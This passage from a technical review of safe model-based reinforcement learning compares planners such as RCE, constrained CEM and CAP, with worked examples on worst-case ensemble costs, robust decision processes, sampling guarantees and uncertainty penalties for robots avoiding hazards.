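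Each planner collected its own data, so differences between the trained models could have caused some of the gap. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) ruled this out on Point Goal 1 by giving all three planners the same fixed models and random seed. They report the test in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, a shorter version of the paper. RCE still had the lowest cost. In one difficult layout, it gave up some reward and had no violations, while the cost of both baselines rose sharply. The planning method itself therefore affects cost, at least on this task.

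It is less clear which part of the planning is responsible. The formula for the penalised score has an average where RCE has a maximum, but according to the text, the baselines sample trajectories as RCE does, which it describes as a worst-case estimate. If the baselines did use the maximum, the experiments don't measure its effect. If they used the average, RCE differs from them in both the maximum and the filter, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. Neither paper tests a filter that uses the average.

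The results for random shooting also raise doubts about the explanation based on unsafe elites. Random shooting has no elites, yet it had about as many violations as penalised CEM. And since CEM returns the best plan it has found in any round, a large enough penalty should have made it return a safe plan whenever it had sampled one. λ may have been too small; the paper calls it large but doesn't give its value. Or random shooting may have found too few safe plans near the hazards because it never refines its samples, in which case the two baselines failed for different reasons.

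The discount factors also differ. Penalised CEM used 0.98 for both reward and cost, so a violation eight steps ahead counted 87% as much as one on the next step. With RCE's β = 0.4, it counts 0.16% as much. When every plan leads to a violation, RCE therefore tends to select one that delays it, which gives the robot more chances to replan. This may have helped RCE independently of the filter and the maximum.

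The paper also compares RCE with TRPO-Lagrangian, which learns a policy by trial and error without a model of the robot, and concludes that RCE needs 40 times less data. But its figures for Point Goal 1 are 4 million steps for TRPO-Lagrangian and 10,000 steps, half of them random, for the planners with learned models. That is a factor of 400, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The safety comparison is also uneven, because the target cost per episode was 10 for TRPO-Lagrangian and zero for RCE. When Liu and colleagues gave TRPO-Lagrangian a much lower target, its reward dropped sharply.

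### Comparing the maximum with the mean

OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning methods, provides the comparison missing from the original experiments. Its *Model-based Algorithms* reports results for RCE, a version of Wen and Topcu's constrained CEM that searches over action sequences, and the planner of Chua and colleagues, which ignores costs. Each planner trained for a million steps, and the cost limit was 1 per episode.

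| Planner | Reward, Point Goal 1 | Cost, Point Goal 1 | Reward, Car Goal 1 | Cost, Car Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 27.7 ± 0.1 | 49.2 ± 2.7 | 33.1 ± 1.3 | 61.2 ± 7.2 |
| Constrained CEM (mean) | 25.0 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 1.3 | 27.6 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.3 |
| RCE (maximum) | 25.4 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.9 |

Filtering reduced the cost by a factor of at least 20 and the reward by 8–17%. Using the ensemble's maximum instead of its mean did not visibly improve safety. On Point Goal 1, both planners slightly exceeded the limit.

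This benchmark hardly tests the maximum, so its results don't show that the maximum is useless. The two planners in OmniSafe (2023) share almost all their code, but one takes the maximum over a plan's simulated rollouts at each step, while the constrained CEM planner takes the mean. Both then scale the result up to a 1,000-step episode and compare it with the limit. Suppose the horizon is eight steps, the planner simulates each plan 20 times, and a single rollout contains a single violation. The scaled cost is 1,000/8 = 125 with the maximum and 125/20 = 6.25 with the mean. Both are well above 1, so both planners reject the plan.

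If each step has a cost of either 0 or 1, the two planners accept exactly the same plans unless the number of rollouts times the horizon reaches 1,000. Below that, a limit of 1 per episode works like a limit of zero, so the planners can behave differently only when too few plans pass and they have to rank the rest by cost. A proper test of the maximum would need a higher limit, or costs that vary with the severity of the harm.

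OmniSafe also departs from the published algorithm by not discounting the cost and, like Wen and Topcu, by keeping a full set of elites when too few plans pass. Unsafe plans can therefore enter the elite set, which Liu and colleagues blamed for the failures of penalised CEM. Costs still stayed low. This suggests that a planner doesn't need the rule of keeping only safe elites, although OmniSafe's results don't include a version with that rule for comparison.

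*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on using the maximum. They trained an ensemble to estimate long-term cost and tried different ways of combining its members' estimates during training. When they used the maximum to compute the ensemble's training targets, it overestimated the cost and the robot performed worse. The minimum underestimated the cost and led to dangerous violations, and the average worked best. When they used the ensemble to train the policy, the maximum was generally safer than the average, but on two tasks it lowered the reward without making the robot any safer. The cost estimates were continuous, so the maximum and the average differed. These experiments tested training, so a filter on plans might behave differently.

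### Late violations and limits above zero

The cost discount of 0.4 leaves the later part of a plan with almost no weight:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.064 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

With a limit of zero, the discount doesn't affect which plans pass, because any predicted violation makes W positive. But the last four weights add up to only 0.042, so a limit as small as 0.05 would accept a plan that every model predicts will end with four steps inside a hazard. The planner would in effect be checking only four steps ahead, and a fast robot may not be able to stop within four steps.

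The discount also determines how RCE ranks plans when none passes. The weights of steps 2 to 8 add up to 0.67, less than the weight of step 1. A plan that brushes against a vase on the first step and is clean afterwards has a discounted cost of 1. A plan that enters a hazard on the second step and stays there to the end has a discounted cost of 0.67, so RCE ranks the second plan higher. Delaying harm is useful if replanning finds a way to avoid it in the meantime, but if it doesn't, the robot spends seven steps in the hazard instead of one step touching a vase.

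Latyshev and colleagues tested limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the predicted cost of a plan, using a constrained CEM planner that looked three steps ahead. Only very small limits kept the robot safe, and with these it lost much of its reward. Because the limit applies to three steps at a time, they calculate that a limit of 1 could allow about 70 violations in an episode of 200 steps.

They also tried adding a learned estimate of the cost beyond the horizon, with limits from 1 to 25. Early in training this estimate was high, because the robot's behaviour was still unsafe. With a low limit, the robot hardly explored and learned little until the estimate fell, while higher limits led to a steep rise in violations. Their own system replaces the fixed limit with the average predicted cost of plans that a learned policy generates, so the limit changes as the policy improves.

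### The cost model is outside the maximum

The original RCE has to learn which states are harmful as well as how the robot moves. Liu and colleagues train a single classifier to identify harmful states, using 400 decision trees built with LightGBM, and apply it to every ensemble member's predicted states. If the classifier mistakes a harmful state for a safe one, every rollout through that state looks safe, and the maximum cost over the models is zero however many models there are. For example, if the classifier places the edge of a hazard 5 cm inside its true edge, a plan that stops the robot 3 cm inside the hazard will pass even if every model predicts the stop correctly.

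Such mistakes are likely because harmful states are rare in the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that a classifier that labels every state as safe can still be right most of the time, so they store safe and unsafe examples separately and cap the ratio of safe to unsafe ones in training. But a robot that rarely enters hazards supplies few examples of them, so a planner that avoids harm also slows the training of its own classifier. The classifier is also trained on real states but has to judge predicted ones, which may look unlike anything the robot has observed.

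The OmniSafe results don't measure this problem because OmniSafe gives the planner the simulator's own rule for computing cost from the robot's observations, so only the predicted motion can be wrong. The benchmark's low costs therefore come from an easier task than the one Liu and colleagues set. On a real robot, an engineer would have to write such a rule by hand or learn it from data.

Latyshev and colleagues instead use an ensemble of cost models with a single dynamics model. Their planner uses the highest immediate cost that any cost model predicts, but if the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the robot will turn in time, every cost model evaluates the same wrong trajectory. A planner could combine the two approaches by applying every cost model to the rollouts of every dynamics model. With five of each, it would have to evaluate 25 costs for every step of every plan, and it would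 still accept an unsafe plan if all the cost models had learned the same mistake from the same data.

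## How many models the plan must satisfy

RCE tests each plan against four or five networks and takes the highest cost any of them predicts at each step. A designer could instead add up each network's costs before comparing them, ignore the most pessimistic networks, or use hundreds of models. The choice determines which plans pass, and only some of these methods come with a proof of safety.

### Three ways to take the worst case

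Suppose two models predict the following costs for a plan of three steps.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum at each step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving out the discount, RCE's rule of taking the maximum at each step gives the plan a cost of 2. If the planner instead adds up each model's costs and takes the larger total, the cost is 1. If either model is right, the robot will violate the constraint only once, so 2 is too high. With M models, taking the maximum at each step can overstate the highest total by a factor of up to M. Like the choice between maximum and mean, the choice between these two methods makes no difference when the limit is zero. When the limit is 1, the plan passes if the planner compares totals and fails if it takes the maximum at each step.

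Under both rules, each model simulates the whole plan by itself. A stricter test lets an imaginary adversary switch models at every step, with each model continuing from the state that the previous one predicted. Suppose a robot 45 cm from a hazard brakes for two steps. Model A predicts it will travel 30 cm in the first step and 10 cm in the second, while model B predicts 20 cm in each. Both models predict that the robot will stop after 40 cm, so the plan passes even with a limit of zero. The adversary can use A for the first step and B for the second, which takes the robot 50 cm forward and 5 cm into the hazard.

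Whether this could happen depends on why the models differ. If A describes one type of brake and B another, the adversary's combination is impossible, because the robot has only one type. But if A and B are two networks trained on the same data, the real robot may behave like A at high speed and like B at low speed, just as the combination predicts.

### Robust decision processes and rectangular sets

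An adversary of this kind is standard in the theory of robust Markov decision processes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process as a game in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities from the permitted set and can base each choice on everything that has happened so far.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two forms of this set in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses independently for each state-action pair. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses jointly for all actions at a state, but independently across states.

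This independence allows a computer to find the worst case step by step. Let β(s) be the highest probability that the adversary can give to reaching an unsafe state from s when the agent acts as safely as possible. Then β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = min_a max_p Σ p(s′) β(s′),

where p ranges over the permitted probabilities for state s and action a, and the sum runs over the next states s′.

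Suppose a robot slid into a hazard on 10 of 100 recorded turns. A 95% confidence interval for the probability of sliding runs from about 5% to 18%. If a route contains two such turns, the estimate of 10% per turn gives a 19% chance of ending in the hazard, and the worst case of 18% per turn gives 1 − 0.82² = 33%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also learn their permitted sets from samples, so that the sets contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. They block every policy whose worst-case probability of failure exceeds a limit. In their experiments this kept the agent safe, while a method that relied on point estimates could exceed the limit.

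The calculation is practical when there are finitely many states or the designer can group them into finitely many classes. With continuous positions and speeds, a planner would have to simulate every possible sequence of models. For five models and eight steps, that means 5⁸ = 390,625 rollouts per plan instead of five.

Letting the adversary choose again at every step can also be far too pessimistic. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, point out that a machine's unknown dynamics usually stay the same from one step to the next. Controllers that add the largest possible error at each step ignore this. Prajapat and colleagues instead propose drawing many complete functions from a Gaussian process, each a possible version of the dynamics, and simulating the plan in each one from start to finish.

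Only the gap between the real system and the closest sampled function then builds up along the rollout. In the earlier example, a one-step error of 1 cm with L = 1.5 could grow to 49 cm after eight steps. If one sampled function is always within 0.1 cm of the real system, the bound around its rollout is 4.9 cm, plus an allowance for noise. Because the closest function is unknown, the planner leaves this margin around the rollouts of all the sampled functions. As the robot moves, the method discards functions that are inconsistent with the observed motion, so later plans must satisfy fewer models.

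### Ignoring the most pessimistic models

A planner can accept a plan even if the most pessimistic model predicts a cost above the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the planner tests a plan in 20 models. Seventeen predict a cost of 0, two predict 1, and one predicts 10. Whether the plan passes depends on how the planner combines these predictions.

| Rule | Cost of the plan | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
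| Average of all models | 0.6 | yes |
| 90% quantile | 1 | yes |
| Average of the worst 10% | 5.5 | no |
| Maximum | 10 | no |

The 90% quantile is the lowest cost for which at least 90% of the models predict that cost or less. It does not depend on how far the remaining predictions exceed it. If the highest prediction rose from 10 to 100, the quantile would still be 1, but the average of the worst 10% of predictions, called the conditional value at risk, would rise to 50.5.

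In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) call the full worst case overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. They optimise the average over the permitted set instead. Their aim is high reward on new tasks, where good results in some environments can offset a poor result in another, but good results elsewhere can't offset a robot's collision.

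With five models, both intermediate rules reduce to taking the maximum, because each model is 20% of the ensemble. The share of models that predict a plan is safe can differ from the probability that it is safe. If 18 of 20 networks predict no harm, the chance of harm could be well above or below 10%, depending on how well the networks' disagreement reflects their error.

Scenario optimisation relates the number of models to how reliably the plan will be safe. The planner draws models at random from a known distribution and chooses a plan that is safe in all of them. If it draws enough, the plan will probably be safe in most further draws. However, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that this does not certify a particular real system unless that system is also a draw from the distribution.

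Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, adjust the level of caution in a different way, by limiting how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. The method comes from linear optimisation, and the limit is written Γ. Suppose each of a plan's eight steps could carry the robot up to 5 cm further than predicted. The full worst case is 40 cm, but with Γ = 3 the planner allows for only 15 cm. With Γ = 0 it allows for no error, and with Γ = 8 it allows for the full 40 cm.

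For n independent errors that are equally likely to go either way, the chance of exceeding the allowance is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). With eight errors, Γ has to be 6.9 to bring this bound down to 5%, which is only slightly less than allowing for all eight. With 100 errors, a Γ of 24.5 is enough. However, a learned model's errors along a rollout are rarely independent, so the bound usually doesn't apply. If the model underestimates the braking distance at one step, it will probably do so at the next, and the robot may overshoot at all eight steps.

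### A constraint for every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues build on the sampling idea of Prajapat and colleagues and prove that their method is safe. The method learns a policy over many episodes of T steps each, and every policy it runs during learning must be safe. It starts with a prior model of the dynamics, from a simulator or recorded data, and a Gaussian process that describes how the real dynamics might deviate from that model.

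1. Draw M functions from the Gaussian process. Each one predicts the next state for every state and action.
2. Wherever a function leaves the confidence interval μ ± βσ of the Gaussian process, move it to the nearest edge. If the interval for a braking distance runs from 10 to 14 cm and the function predicts 20 cm, it now predicts 14 cm.
3. Compute the expected total cost of a policy separately in each function. Among the policies that stay within the tightened limit in all M functions, choose the one with the highest reward under the mean model.
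4. Run the policy for one episode, add the new data to the Gaussian process, and go back to step 2.

Each function simulates whole episodes by itself, so the worst case in step 3 is the maximum of the episode totals. The method also requires the policies to visit uncertain states, so that the robot keeps learning.

Write d for the cost limit (C in the earlier notation) and f_m for the m-th function after clipping. The condition in step 3 is

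J_c(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ_ζ for every m from 1 to M.

The proof requires at least one of the M functions to be within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, but nobody needs to know which one. A policy that passes in all the functions also passes in that one, and its real cost is at most Δ_ζ higher than its cost there. The clipping in step 2 keeps that function close to the truth. As long as the truth lies inside the interval, moving an outside prediction to the edge brings it closer to the truth. Safety requires clipping only to the bounds known before the first episode. Clipping to the data as well makes the method less cautious as it learns.

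Vignola and colleagues derive the tightening term from the noise:

Δ_ζ = ζ √d_x · T² · C_max / σ_w.

Here d_x is the number of state variables, C_max is the highest possible cost of a step, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. If two models' predictions differ by only a small fraction of σ_w, the noise makes their outcomes hard to tell apart, so their expected costs are similar. With two state variables and C_max = 1, a tightening of 0.1 requires ζ to be about a thousandth of σ_w for eight steps and about two millionths of σ_w for 200 steps. As the noise goes to zero, the tightening grows without limit, so a system without randomness needs a different proof. Vignola and colleagues mention one that assumes smooth dynamics, costs and policies, but the data it needs grows exponentially with the episode's length.

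The safety theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The noise is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ_w at every step and no dependence between steps.
- For each state variable, the difference between the true dynamics and the prior model has a known bound B, as measured by the kernel.
- At least one policy stays below the limit by some margin Δ in every model that the prior knowledge allows, and ζ is small enough to keep Δ_ζ below that margin.

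Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that the method runs has a true expected cost of at most d. One δ covers the chance that no sampled function is close enough, and the other covers the chance that the confidence intervals don't contain the true values. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds with probability at least 90%. It applies only to the average cost, so a single episode can go over the limit.

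### How many samples the theorem requires

The number of samples follows from the probability that a single random function is close to the true function. For one state variable, this probability is at least exp(−(½B² + φ)). The term ½B² accounts for the distance between the prior mean and the true function. The small-ball exponent φ is defined so that a random function stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere with probability exp(−φ), which is 13.5% when φ = 2.

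The function has to be close in all d_x state variables at once. The method draws each variable's function independently, so the chances multiply. The probability that all M samples miss must be at most δ, which gives

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−d_x(½B² + φ))).

With B = 1, φ = 2 and two state variables, a sample is close with probability exp(−5), or 0.67%. For δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 440 samples. Each further state variable multiplies this number by about 12.

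| State variables | Samples required (B = 1, φ = 2, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 440 |
| 4 | 66,000 |
| 6 | 9.8 million |

For the four-legged robot in Singh's study, which has 45 state variables, the required number of samples would have 50 digits. The number also grows quickly with B, the bound on the model's error. With two state variables, raising B from 1 to 2 increases it from 440 to 8,900. Increasing confidence has a much smaller effect, since reducing δ by a factor of ten, to 0.005, requires only about 780 samples.

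An exponent of 2 is optimistically low. Even at a single point, a normally distributed value lies within 0.17 standard deviations of its mean only 13.5% of the time, so φ = 2 implies that ζ is at least 17% of the prior's standard deviation. The eight-step example above needs a much smaller ζ. If the noise is a tenth as large as the prior's standard deviation, ζ must be about a ten-thousandth of that deviation, and the formula requires at least a billion samples for two state variables. Prajapat and colleagues give known upper bounds on φ for common kernels. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound grows like (log(1/ζ))^(d+1), where d counts both state and action variables. For the rougher Matérn kernels, it grows faster, as a power of 1/ζ.

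Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative bound and report that far fewer samples work in practice. Redrawing the functions after the Gaussian process has learned from data could also reduce the number needed, because the new functions would start out closer to the truth. But the required number would then depend on the data, and the chance of failure would have to be spread over all the episodes.

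### Experiments with 30 functions and five networks

In their experiments, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five networks for larger systems. Even with B = 1, φ = 2 and two state variables, the theorem guarantees only an 18% chance that one of 30 samples is close enough. It offers no guarantee for the five networks, because they are not random draws from a Gaussian process. Possibly none of them is close to the truth, and all five may share the same error.

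The main Gaussian process experiments also depart from the theory in how they sample. The planner draws a new random prediction at each step, following a scheme from Chua and colleagues, instead of drawing a complete function. This resembles switching models at random, and it lets errors partly cancel. If each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the total error after eight steps has a standard deviation of 2.8 cm, compared with 8 cm if the error stayed the same from step to step. Vignola and colleagues compared this scheme with drawing complete functions on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. Neither approach led to a violation. A third version, which redrew complete functions after every episode, had small violations on the cart task.

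The planner doesn't strictly filter policies either. For each model whose predicted cost exceeds the tightened limit, it subtracts a fixed weight times the excess from the reward. The network version adjusts its weights during training. Ma and colleagues proved that when a constraint must hold in the worst case, replacing it with a weighted penalty can change the best achievable value. Their counterexample has two states and one uncertain probability. For ordinary constrained decision processes, the two values agree under mild conditions. Ma and colleagues add that a method that adjusts the weights can still find the best policy despite the gap. But the safety theorem assumes that the chosen policy satisfies every constraint, which a penalty does not guarantee.

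On both simulated tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode across five random seeds. A version that constrained only the mean of the Gaussian process exceeded the limit on both. The worst case can matter more on these tasks than on OmniSafe's benchmark, where almost any predicted violation exceeded the limit. The cost here is continuous (the pendulum's speed or the cart's distance from the centre), so a policy can meet the limit under the mean model and still exceed it in one of the samples.

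The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car driving around a stack of tyres, with the controller choosing an action 60 times a second. To cope with delays, the networks received the last five measurements as well as past commands, a total of 45 numbers. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit that permitted light contact. The researchers first recorded 25,000 steps with a safe but suboptimal policy and trained the models on them. Over the next 75 episodes, the method improved the reward and stayed within the limit. A version that constrained only the average of the five cost estimates, starting from the same models, had higher costs during training. The test used only three random seeds, so it is weak evidence about rare collisions.

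A broader set of simulated comparisons used five networks on five tasks, including reaching a goal in Safety Gym and controlling a humanoid and a four-legged robot. For each task, Vignola and colleagues trained five starting models on recorded data and continued from each with five random seeds. Their method satisfied the constraint in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, another safe learning method. MBPO, a standard method without added caution, violated the constraint on some tasks. Constraining the average over the networks gave similar reward but did not reliably satisfy the constraint. The 25 runs per task are less informative than 25 independent experiments because they share five starting models and one set of recordings.

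Vignola and colleagues also varied the ensemble size on the cart task. Five networks were enough to keep every episode safe, and larger ensembles stayed further below the limit but earned slightly less reward.

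## Charging uncertainty as extra cost

Cost inflation adds a penalty to a plan's predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, then compares the total with the limit. It can therefore reject a plan that every model in an ensemble predicts is safe, which a planner that only tests the plan in each model cannot do. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called CAP. They proved that a large enough penalty keeps the robot within its limit, and added a rule that adjusts the penalty during training.

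### One plan and two weights

Suppose the model predicts a total cost of 7 for a plan, the limit is 10, and the model's uncertainty adds up to 4 over the steps of the plan. With a penalty weight κ, the plan passes if

7 + 4κ ≤ 10.

The plan passes at κ = 0.5, where its inflated cost is 9, but fails at κ = 1, where its inflated cost is 11. A second plan has a higher predicted cost of 8.5 but an uncertainty of only 1, so it passes at both weights.

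The right weight on the uncertainty penalty depends on how much the model can underestimate the real cost for each unit of uncertainty. To calculate this, we need to know how errors in the predicted next state lead to errors in the predicted total cost.

### From prediction error to cost error

Let J(π) be the average total cost of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its average total cost in the model, with a cost t steps ahead weighted by γ^t. Let V(s) be the real robot's average total cost when it starts in state s and follows π. After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability p(s′|s,a) in reality and p̂(s′|s,a) in the model.

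1. Imagine rollouts that follow the model for the first k steps and reality from then on. Call their average cost W_k. W_0 is the real cost J. As k grows, W_k approaches Ĵ, because discounting shrinks the cost of everything after step k.
2. Compare W_k with W_(k+1). Both kinds of rollout use the model to reach some state s and action a after k steps. In the first kind reality then supplies the next state, and in the second kind the model does. From there both continue in reality, at a further cost of V(s′).
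3. The two averages therefore differ only through that one step. If Ê_k is the average over the states and actions that the model reaches after k steps, then

   W_k − W_(k+1) = γ^(k+1) Ê_k[ Σ (p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′) ],

   where the sum runs over the next states s′.
4. Add up these differences for all k. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

   J − Ĵ = Σ_k γ^(k+1) Ê_k[ Σ (p(s′|s,a) − p̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′) ].

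The planner doesn't know p or V, so it needs an upper bound. Let d(s,a) be half the sum of |p − p̂| over all next states. This distance is 0 if the model is right about the step and at most 1. If V always lies between 0 and some V_max, the inner sum is at most V_max · d(s,a), and so

J ≤ Ĵ + Σ_k γ^k Ê_k[ γ V_max d(s,a) ].

Ma and colleagues call this bound the cost simulation lemma. It is useful because the averages are taken over the states that the simulated robot visits, so the planner can compute them without knowing where the real robot would go.

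For example, suppose a robot makes one risky turn at the start of an episode. It actually slides into a hazardous area 10% of the time, but the model predicts 4%. Sliding leads to a further cost of 20, not sliding adds no cost, and γ is 0.99. The predicted cost is 0.99 × 0.04 × 20 = 0.79 and the real cost is 1.98. The distance d is 0.06, so the lemma's upper bound on the gap is 0.99 × 20 × 0.06 = 1.19, which equals the actual gap.

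Suppose the planner adds γ V_max u(s,a) to the cost at every step, where u is its estimate of d. If u is at least as large as d for every state and action, the inflated cost is at least as large as the real one, so any policy whose inflated cost stays within C is safe in reality.

The condition has to hold everywhere. In the example, an estimate of u = 0.05 gives an inflated cost of 1.78. With a limit of 1.8, the plan would pass even though its real cost would exceed the limit. A planner that searches many policies for high reward will tend to find places where u is too low, for the same reason that it finds the model's other underestimates.

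The lemma is correct, but the first line of its printed proof is wrong. It has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) on one side and uses the cost-to-go in the model where it should use the real V. The paper also allows functions between −1 and 1, which makes the correct distance the full sum of |p − p̂|, but then uses half that sum. Half is enough when costs are never negative, as in the derivation above. If costs could be negative, the charge might have to be twice as large.

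Ma and colleagues also state a more general form of the lemma that allows other distances. For a robot with continuous positions, suppose that moving the next state by 1 cm never changes V by more than 2. The charge for a prediction that is off by 1 cm then never needs to exceed 2γ, whatever V_max is. But V can jump at the edge of a hazard, so no such limit exists there.

### The charge that the theorem requires

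If there are finitely many states and actions, the planner can estimate each p̂ by counting. For |S| states, |A| actions and n recorded samples of a pair (s,a), Ma and colleagues set

u(s,a) = √( |S|/(8n) · ln(4|S||A|/δ) )

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes the inflated test is safe.

To see how large this is, take 64 states, 4 actions, 500 samples of every pair, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99. The logarithm is 9.93 and u is 0.40. If a step costs at most 1, V_max is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the charge per step is

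0.99 × 100 × 0.40 ≈ 39.

The true cost is at most 1 per step and at most 100 in total for any policy. The uncertainty charge alone adds up to about 3,900, so no policy can satisfy any meaningful limit.

More data helps slowly, because the charge falls with the square root of n. Bringing it down to 0.1 per step takes about 78 million samples of each pair, or 20 billion in all. Even then it would add 10 to every policy's total. If the guarantee has to cover all the policies that the robot tries in 30 episodes of training, the formula divides δ by 30, which raises the original charge from 39 to 46. (The proof also treats the sample counts as fixed in advance. In training they depend on what the robot did earlier, and covering this would make the logarithm a little larger still.)

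A standard inequality for estimated probabilities, which Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003, gives u = 0.23 and a charge of 23 in this example. The printed formula is therefore valid here, but its constant is larger than necessary. With four states or fewer, the formula gives a smaller u than the inequality does, so it needs checking before use on very small problems.

Most of the excess arises because the theorem allows each action to lead to any of the 64 states and neighbouring states to differ in V by the full 100. If a move could reach at most five squares, Weissman's inequality would reduce the charge to about 11. If V also never differed by more than 2 between those squares, the charge would be about 0.2. An engineer can often justify the first assumption, but the second is harder to justify because nobody knows V before the robot has explored.

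When every pair has the same number of samples, as in this example, the charge is the same for every policy and works only as a lower limit on cost. It can steer the robot towards familiar states only if some pairs have more samples than others.

### Charges without the guarantee

The practical version of CAP replaces the theorem's penalty with κ·u(s,a), where u is some convenient measure of uncertainty and the coefficient κ covers all the other factors. On a grid, u is 1/√n, where n is the visit count. Robots with continuous states have no such counts, so u has to come from the learned model.

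Ma and colleagues train five probabilistic networks and use the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. As explained earlier, this score measures predicted noise, not disagreement. It comes from *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning policies from recorded data that subtracts weighted uncertainty from the reward. *MOPO* says the score captures both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, but acknowledges that it is not a true bound on the error. The user sets the weight and should choose a larger one if the score underestimates the error.

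Other researchers were less willing to read epistemic uncertainty into it. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) labels the measure "Max Aleatoric" and compares it with measures that use the members' means. The difference is easy to see with the five networks that predicted stopping distances of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm:

| Measure of uncertainty | If each network predicts 1 cm of noise | If each predicts 0.1 cm |
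|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 1.0 cm | 0.1 cm |
| Largest gap between two means | 4.0 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Standard deviation of the pooled predictions | 1.7 cm | 1.4 cm |

In the right-hand column, a planner that penalizes predicted noise would treat the stop as almost certain. This matters for CAP's test on a simulated running robot. The simulator has no noise, so any noise the networks predict reflects something else, such as a poor fit. Predicted noise may still indicate where the model is wrong, but the method doesn't ensure this. According to *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), a 2022 comparison found that no single measure of uncertainty worked best in all environments.

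For camera images, CAP does use disagreement. Its image model, PlaNet, is a single network that compresses each image into an internal state, so Ma and colleagues train a separate ensemble to predict the next internal state and measure disagreement as the variance of its predictions. To bring this variance close to the scale of the noise measure, they multiply it by 10,000 according to the text, or by 100,000 according to the table of settings. A value of κ is therefore meaningful only in the system it was tuned for. Berger and colleagues later saw this kind of disagreement shrink along a rollout while the error grew, and a penalty based on it would shrink too.

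The planner also has to learn the cost function, as RCE does, but the charge reflects only the uncertainty about motion. When costs are either 0 or 1, CAP's cost network outputs a score that is positive for states it classifies as harmful, and the planner counts a cost of 1 if the score plus the charge is positive. For example, a score of −2 counts as safe with a charge of 1.5 and as harmful with a charge of 2.5. Adding the charge directly to the cost would fail every plan when the limit is zero, because a learned model's uncertainty is never exactly zero.

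CAP plans with constrained CEM. For the running robot, it draws 500 plans of 30 steps in each of five rounds and keeps 50 elites. If too few plans satisfy the cost constraint, it fills the elite set with the plans of lowest inflated cost, as Wen and Topcu do. It returns the mean of the final distribution, whereas RCE returns the best plan it found. CAP never tests that mean, which can be unsafe even when every elite is safe. For example, if half of the elites pass a vase on the left and half on the right, their mean can run straight into it.

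### Limiting uncertainty instead of charging for it

When uncertainty is added to the cost, a low predicted cost can offset high uncertainty. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) train a policy partly on rollouts from an ensemble and limit the ensemble's average disagreement separately from the cost.

Their theory, like CAP's, starts from a bound on the real cost that contains the model's error. The bound uses the largest error over all states and actions, but they replace this maximum with an average because it is intractable and could penalise learning too heavily. If the average disagreement is above a set limit, they mix in more real data. For example, with a disagreement of 0.5 and a limit of 0.2, 60% of the training data would have to be real to bring the mixture's average down to 0.2.

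An average can stay low even when a few steps are very uncertain, if most of the others are familiar. Zanger and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times less data than model-free methods and satisfied the constraints about as well. They claim approximate safety, and their method, like the practical version of CAP, has no guarantee.

### Adjusting the weight after each episode

Without a theorem to fix κ, someone has to choose it. Ma and colleagues let the robot's own experience do this. After each episode they measure its real cost J and update

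κ ← max(0, κ + α(J − C)),

where α is a learning rate. If the episode cost more than the limit, the charge goes up. If it cost less, the charge goes down.

The earlier plan has a predicted cost of 7, an uncertainty of 4 and a limit of 10. With α = 0.1 and κ = 1, its inflated cost is 11, so it fails and the robot chooses a more cautious plan that costs 6. The update lowers κ to 0.6, and the original plan passes with an inflated cost of 9.4. If its actual cost is 13, κ rises to 0.9 and the plan fails again at 10.6, but the robot had to exceed the limit once before κ rose enough to reject the plan.

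The rule corrects for some errors in the uncertainty measure. If predicted noise is three times too small everywhere, κ can settle at three times the value otherwise needed. But a single weight can't correct a measure that is six times too small at one step and forty times too small later, as Singh found for one robot. The rule also lowers κ as long as the robot stays under the limit, including in the episodes before a rare hazard appears. Its target is a cost of C, and when a noisy cost averages C, many episodes exceed it.

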